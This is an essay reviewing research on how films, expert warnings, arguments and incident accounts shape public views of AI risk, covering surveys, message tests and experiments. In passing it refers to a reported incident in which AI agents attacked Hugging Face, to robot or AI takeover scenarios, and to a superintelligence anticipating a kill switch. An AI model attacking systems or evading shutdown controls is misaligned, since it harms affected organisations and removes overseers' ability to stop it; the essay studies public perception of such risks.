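Respondents who thought entertainment's depiction of AI realistic held different beliefs from those who thought it unrealistic. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. The last two rows leave out people with no definite view.

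| Belief about AI | Entertainment is realistic | Entertainment is not realistic |
|---|---|---|
| It can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| It can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic about its future | 83% | 64% |
| I could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% |

The difference on world takeover is the smallest in the table and may be due to chance. Nader and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.005, meaning that if there were no real link, a difference this large would turn up in only one in 200 such surveys. A standard test on the counts in the table gives about 0.19, or nearly one in five. The published figure may also include people who had no firm opinion about realism, but the evidence for a link is still weaker than it first appears.

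The larger differences in the table do not fit the idea that films spread panic. People who find films realistic are more hopeful about AI and much more open to feeling affection for it. They are also less likely to say that it can take jobs or spy on people, which may be more worrying, since AI was already doing some of both. But the table does not show whether people's views of AI or their views of the films came first. Someone who hopes for a companion like Samantha in *Her* may find the film realistic for that reason.

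The students in Budapest were less easily misled by films about AI than critics of science fiction sometimes assume. Only two of the 60 considered their depiction of AI highly realistic, and only six dismissed it completely. Most thought that films exaggerate a real problem because a story needs conflict, and they expected milder versions of what they had seen. A few found the films so negative that they became more favourable to AI.

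Students who thought something like a robot takeover might happen usually put it 100 or 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter worry that such distant, vivid dangers draw attention from present ones, such as biased software and misinformation. People who fear superintelligence have a different worry, that someone who expects the danger in 2150 will see little need to ask for rules now. Films do not always set the danger so far off, and in *Terminator 2* Skynet becomes self-aware in 1997. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot, which was Kelsey Piper's complaint about *The Terminator*.

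By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT, and they relied less on films. They talked more about jobs, misinformation and fairness. Some thought ChatGPT made the films look more plausible, while others thought it showed how exaggerated they were. The two rounds involved different students, which could explain part of the change. But it makes sense that films matter most to people who have no other source of information about AI. This is also a reason for caution about the American surveys, which date from 2020, more than two years before most people had talked to a chatbot and six years before the Hugging Face incident.

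### Nuclear war, climate change and rebellion

Films about other disasters give some idea of how much films about AI might change opinions. Around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on one evening in November 1983. Both its supporters and its critics expected it to strengthen opposition to nuclear weapons, but pollsters who questioned people before and after the broadcast found little change in opinions about arms policy. The film may have upset people without changing their minds, or shown them what they already believed about nuclear war.

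*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming brings on an ice age within days, had a smaller audience but affected it more noticeably. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed Americans around the film's release and found that those who had seen it were more worried about global warming and more willing to act on it. Some may have seen it because they were already worried. Only about a tenth of American adults had seen the film, so it barely affected the country as a whole. If a film makes an extra 10% of its viewers worried, and a tenth of the population sees it, the national figure rises by one percentage point. A typical poll of 1,000 people cannot reliably detect a change that small.

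Tristan Harris hopes that *The AI Doc* will do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a hostile review, calls that hope "a glaring warning sign". Both assume the film will influence viewers, but neither has evidence for this, because nobody appears to have published a study of its viewers. Researchers could get some fairly easily by inviting people at random to see the film either now or in a month, and questioning both groups before the second one sees it.

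A study of how AI films affect audiences should ask about more than AI. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, the genre that includes *The Hunger Games*. Dystopian stories made people more willing to say that radical political action, especially violent action, can be justified. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, although many critics of the genre would have predicted both effects.

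Audiences can learn things from a story that researchers don't think to ask about. Researchers surveying viewers after *The Terminator* would normally ask whether AI is dangerous. They would miss a viewer whose opinion of AI had not changed but who now believed that the right response to a dangerous company is to blow up its laboratory, as the heroes do in the sequel. Jones and Paris studied dystopian fiction in general, so it is unknown whether films about AI have this effect.

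### An audience without a control group

A researcher measuring the effect of films about AI over the past half century would need people who grew up without them, and very few Americans did. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. That 19% would make a poor comparison group because they may be older or less interested in technology than other people, and many of them will know about killer robots from jokes and newspaper illustrations.

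Surveys that compare heavy and light viewers can therefore show a difference that films did not cause, as in the invented example about robots, or miss an effect that films did have. If *The Terminator* had made every American slightly more afraid of AI, including those who knew it only from other people's jokes, viewers and non-viewers would give the same answers, and a survey would show no effect. The null results from Brewer and colleagues and from Young and Carpenter could mean that films have not influenced the public, or that they influenced it evenly and long ago.

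Paul Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*, asks in his book how the debate on autonomous weapons would have gone if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films, and whether people would fear such weapons at all (quoted by ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank, 2018). Young and Carpenter's respondents gave good reasons for their fear that did not mention films. But people do not always know where their ideas come from. The seven students who denied any influence, for example, then brought up science fiction.

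A country with different stories about AI might serve as a rough control group, although it would differ from America in many other ways. Few studies have made this comparison. Bode (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, points out that most studies of public opinion on weaponised AI cover a single country, usually a Western one, and that it is unclear how far the best-known stories about AI matter elsewhere. Hungary would not work as a control group, because Vicsek and Pinter heard no references to specifically Hungarian science fiction in 60 interviews in Budapest.

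## Stories compared with arguments, expert warnings and policy messages

Researchers and officials usually warn about AI through probabilities, signed statements, reports and arguments rather than stories. The effects of these messages are easier to test than those of films, because the messages take minutes to read and few people have grown up with them.

### Numbers, signatures and reports

The shortest expert warnings give only a probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. People in the field call such an estimate "p(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk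 and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one computer scientist who puts his at 99% and another, Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero. Listeners can tell from such a number how worried an expert is, but not what would go wrong. When experts disagree this much, listeners can choose the one they like.

An open letter offers a list of signatories rather than a story. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton. People who disagreed about much else could sign because the statement gave no probability, cause or remedy. According to *Big bang, low bar*, existential risk from AI was discussed in the White House and 10 Downing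 Street around that time. In a poll that July, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement.

However, agreeing with a sentence takes little effort. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak when the statement came out. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot. Search figures are a rough guide to public concern, as the researchers acknowledge, but news of his death seems to have led more people to search for regulation than the statement did.

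Reports and long arguments can explain the cause. METR's account of the Hugging Face incident describes what the agents did, how the investigators know and what remains unclear. But few people outside the field will read it, and not everyone inside the field knows the arguments either. Of the 111 AI experts Field surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

### Eleven arguments and a lecture

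Two researchers tested arguments they had collected for AI risk on about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was and then estimated the chance again. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy claiming only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

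In the largest round, of about 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate after reading, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate across the polls was 24%, and the real arguments raised it by only about 1.3 percentage points. Participants rated the decoy the third most compelling argument, perhaps meaning that it was a good argument about music, but it was among the worst at raising estimates.

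The least effective argument was the appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners often use. One likely reason is that it included the experts' estimate of about 5%, so a reader who had started at 24% learned that the experts were less worried. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using dangerous tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival species were less effective. The poll was informal and the differences were small, but the results give some support to film-makers who put people at the centre of the story.

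In the first round, each argument was followed by counterarguments, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly. Films rarely list objections to their case, which gives them an advantage regardless of how good that case is.

A lecture produced a larger change. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, spent about 35 more answering questions and objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after.

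The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

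These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate was already ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who organised the survey with the moderator. The survey had no comparison group. Confidence also rose most among newcomers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. It tended to rise with people's estimates of the risk, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. It may also show that newcomers can quickly become confident after hearing mainly one side.

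### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which dangers would make people do something, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

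The method forces people to choose, so a theme can come last even if they care about it. The test also measured what people thought would make them act, without requiring them to sign anything. It included one miniature story, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", which scored so poorly that it lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Readers have no time to become absorbed in a single sentence, so this is weak evidence about longer stories.

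According to the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre worked on the test with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State. The team wants the public to demand rules for AI and says that warnings of mortal danger moved its own members to act, so it had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. It recommends starting with harms that people already recognise and using the resulting pressure to win safety tests and independent audits, which would also help against larger dangers. By this reasoning, the suicide in *Artificial* is a promising subject. But the team accepts that such a campaign could lead only to parental controls on chatbots.

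Some critics worry that talk of extinction is too effective and draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid stories in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

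Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either catastrophe, present harms or benefits, or saw no headlines. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about bias, misinformation and job losses remained higher than concern about extinction.

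One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. This result did not recur in the larger third experiment, so the overall finding is fairly solid for individual readers. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because participants can rate every danger highly, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time.

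### From Hollywood to Hugging Face

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to support its case for catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

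For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with an easily understood account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed like scaremongering to them. They also began to mention films and television, including *2001*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible* and *Star Trek*. Kelsey Piper had complained that the resemblance to films makes people dismiss the danger, but participants in these groups compared a real event to films and took it more seriously.

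The evidence is weaker than this account suggests. Engagious doesn't report any figures, the number of participants or the sponsor. In the August script, the firm also acknowledged that the risk sounds like Hollywood, which probably prompted some of the film titles and may have prevented some objections. The firm changed other parts of the script too, so the whole effect can't be attributed to the incident. Still, an account of a real event has an advantage over a film or a famous name because it is evidence that such a thing can happen.

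In a more careful test in late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). Some emails offered a story and others expert information, while a comparison group received only background on the think tank. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison group and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better.

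Engagement here meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending an online seminar, so the experiment shows what gets an office's attention, not what changes a vote. The stories were also about the present. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives the examples of competition with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Nobody knows whether a story about extinction would have drawn as much engagement.

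### One victim, a future child and a missed appointment

Robert Williams is what psychologists call an identifiable victim. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) describes the widespread belief that people will spend more to save known individuals than to save the same number of strangers who exist only as a statistic.

A later experiment tested this for AI risks. Its 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short text about a risk such as deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI that designs chemical weapons. One version of each text followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the size of the problem. Every text increased concern, but the versions with a victim increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most effective text, about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI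 had designed, was also the only invented one, so a story does not have to be true to cause concern.

Extinction is hard to convey through a story about one person because it has no victims yet and such a story leaves out its scale. A writer can choose one person to stand for everyone, as Roher does with his son in *The AI Doc*. An experiment on climate change gives some reason to doubt that this would change policy. In it, 1,654 American parents read either a factual report or an AI-written letter, presented as coming from an unnamed person in the future or from their own future child. The letters made parents feel more for future generations than the report did, but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. The letter from the parent's own child worked no better than the stranger's.

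Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, made participants the main characters of stories. Their system asks a few questions about a person's life, then generates an event that might happen to that person and what would follow from it. The participant writes the story, and the system suggests the next few words whenever the participant pauses. They ran two experiments, neither about AI risk. In one, with 1,007 people, the participant in the story has to wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts in science funding. In the other, with 894 people, an attack on satellites disrupts the participant's day.

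The comparison groups read a fixed story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated. The table shows the increases in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Subject and comparison | How close the risk felt | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against the fixed story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
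| Satellites, against the fixed story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellites, against unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

An increase of 0.54 would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about 70% of it, while an increase of 0.16 would move them above only 56%. Writing about oneself reliably made the risk feel closer, but it changed opinions about satellites much more than opinions about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less polarising. Writing about oneself might therefore change opinions about AI risk more while people know little about it than after the political parties have taken sides.

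The fixed story about science described a girl whose cancer doctors had cured, while participants wrote about losing access to care, so the plots may explain some of the difference in effect. The experiment also suggests that narrative transportation was not the main cause of the change in opinions. The personal stories seem to have worked mostly by making the subject feel relevant to the participant's life, which a film for millions of people cannot easily do.

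### Fear needs something to do

Health campaigners have been arguing about frightening messages for more than fifty years. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains the theory most relevant to stories about AI, the extended parallel process model. In this model, people tend to deal with a danger if they think it is serious, that some measure would work against it, and that they can take that measure. If they see the threat but no effective measure, they tend to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

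Evidence is mixed on whether frightening messages work only when people feel able to respond to the threat. University of Waterloo's *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts two reviews. A review of six studies found that a threat had an effect only under that condition. A review of 127 studies found that frightening messages generally work, with an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, and work better when they include something effective to do. It found no conditions in which fear backfired. On that evidence, a story that offers no remedy is likely to be less effective, but probably not harmful.

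Most of this research is about health, and much of it measures attitudes but not behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, frightening pictures and text did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination. A person who fears superintelligence can write to a representative, but has less reason to expect results than someone who fears tetanus and can have an injection the same afternoon.

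The ending of a story about AI matters, though it need not be happy. When Ethan Hunt traps the Entity, viewers see that something can be done, but only by him. *AI 2027* leaves the decision to a committee on which almost no reader will ever sit. A tragedy can still offer a remedy if it shows when someone could have used it. *Colossus* could have kept its bleak ending and given viewers something to ask for by having a character demand an off switch in the first scene and lose the argument.

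It is probably better to put the remedy in the plot than in a caption after the last scene, because a list of demands there shows viewers that the film is trying to persuade them. According to *Empathy in Environmental Risk Communication* (2026), people often resist a message when they notice an attempt to persuade them, and entertainment makes the attempt less obvious.

The remedy also has to work. The Engagious script ended with six measures, including government tests, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" at each company, and people supported all six whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A kill switch might well have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but Max in *Writing Doom* would point out that a superintelligence would expect someone to use it. Because audiences respond to measures they believe in, a remedy that wouldn't work could make a frightening story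 just as persuasive as one that would.

### What each form conveys

The ratings in this table are judgements, since nobody has measured most of them.

| Form | Mechanism | Probability | Uncertainty | Personal stakes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's estimate | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Open letter | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Argument or report | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Good |
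| Account of a real incident | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Scenario story | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Story about one victim | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Feature film | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair |

Stories, whether true or invented, convey probability badly, because a scene reads the same however likely its events are. Uncertainty is also difficult for fiction to convey, since the author must choose what happens next, though *AI 2027* partly avoids this by having two endings. An open letter can propose a remedy, as the 2023 call for a six-month pause did, but is too short to defend it.

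Arguments and reports do best in the table, but only among people who read them. A film can reach people who would never open a report, and can make them care about AI risk before they understand it.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

Field's survey came closest to comparing a story with an argument about AI risk. Field randomly assigned experts to read one of four texts: an argument by Stuart Russell, an older warning about other technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future, or an ordinary news article about AI. Field found no significant difference in how the texts changed the experts' beliefs, although the experts rated Russell's argument the most convincing.

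This does not show that stories and arguments work equally well. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the effect size. Groups of 22 would reliably detect only an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, three times the average for frightening health messages. The texts also made different claims, and the readers were experts, many of whom already had firm opinions.

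Several more direct comparisons seem never to have been published:

- the same account of how people could lose control of AI, told to the general public once as a story and once as an argument
- a full-length film about a dangerous AI against a report or lecture on the same danger
- a real incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, against an invented one with the same events
- one story about AI with two endings, only one of which shows a measure that would have worked

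The first would not be hard to run. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people per group, or 1,200 across three groups reading a story, an argument or an unrelated text. Hoes and Gilardi recruited far more. Writing a story and an argument that make the same claims equally well would be harder. The researchers should also question people again a month later, and ask them to explain how the danger would arise as well as how much it worries them. Someone who leaves *The Terminator* terrified of self-aware robots would report a lot of worry but explain the danger badly.
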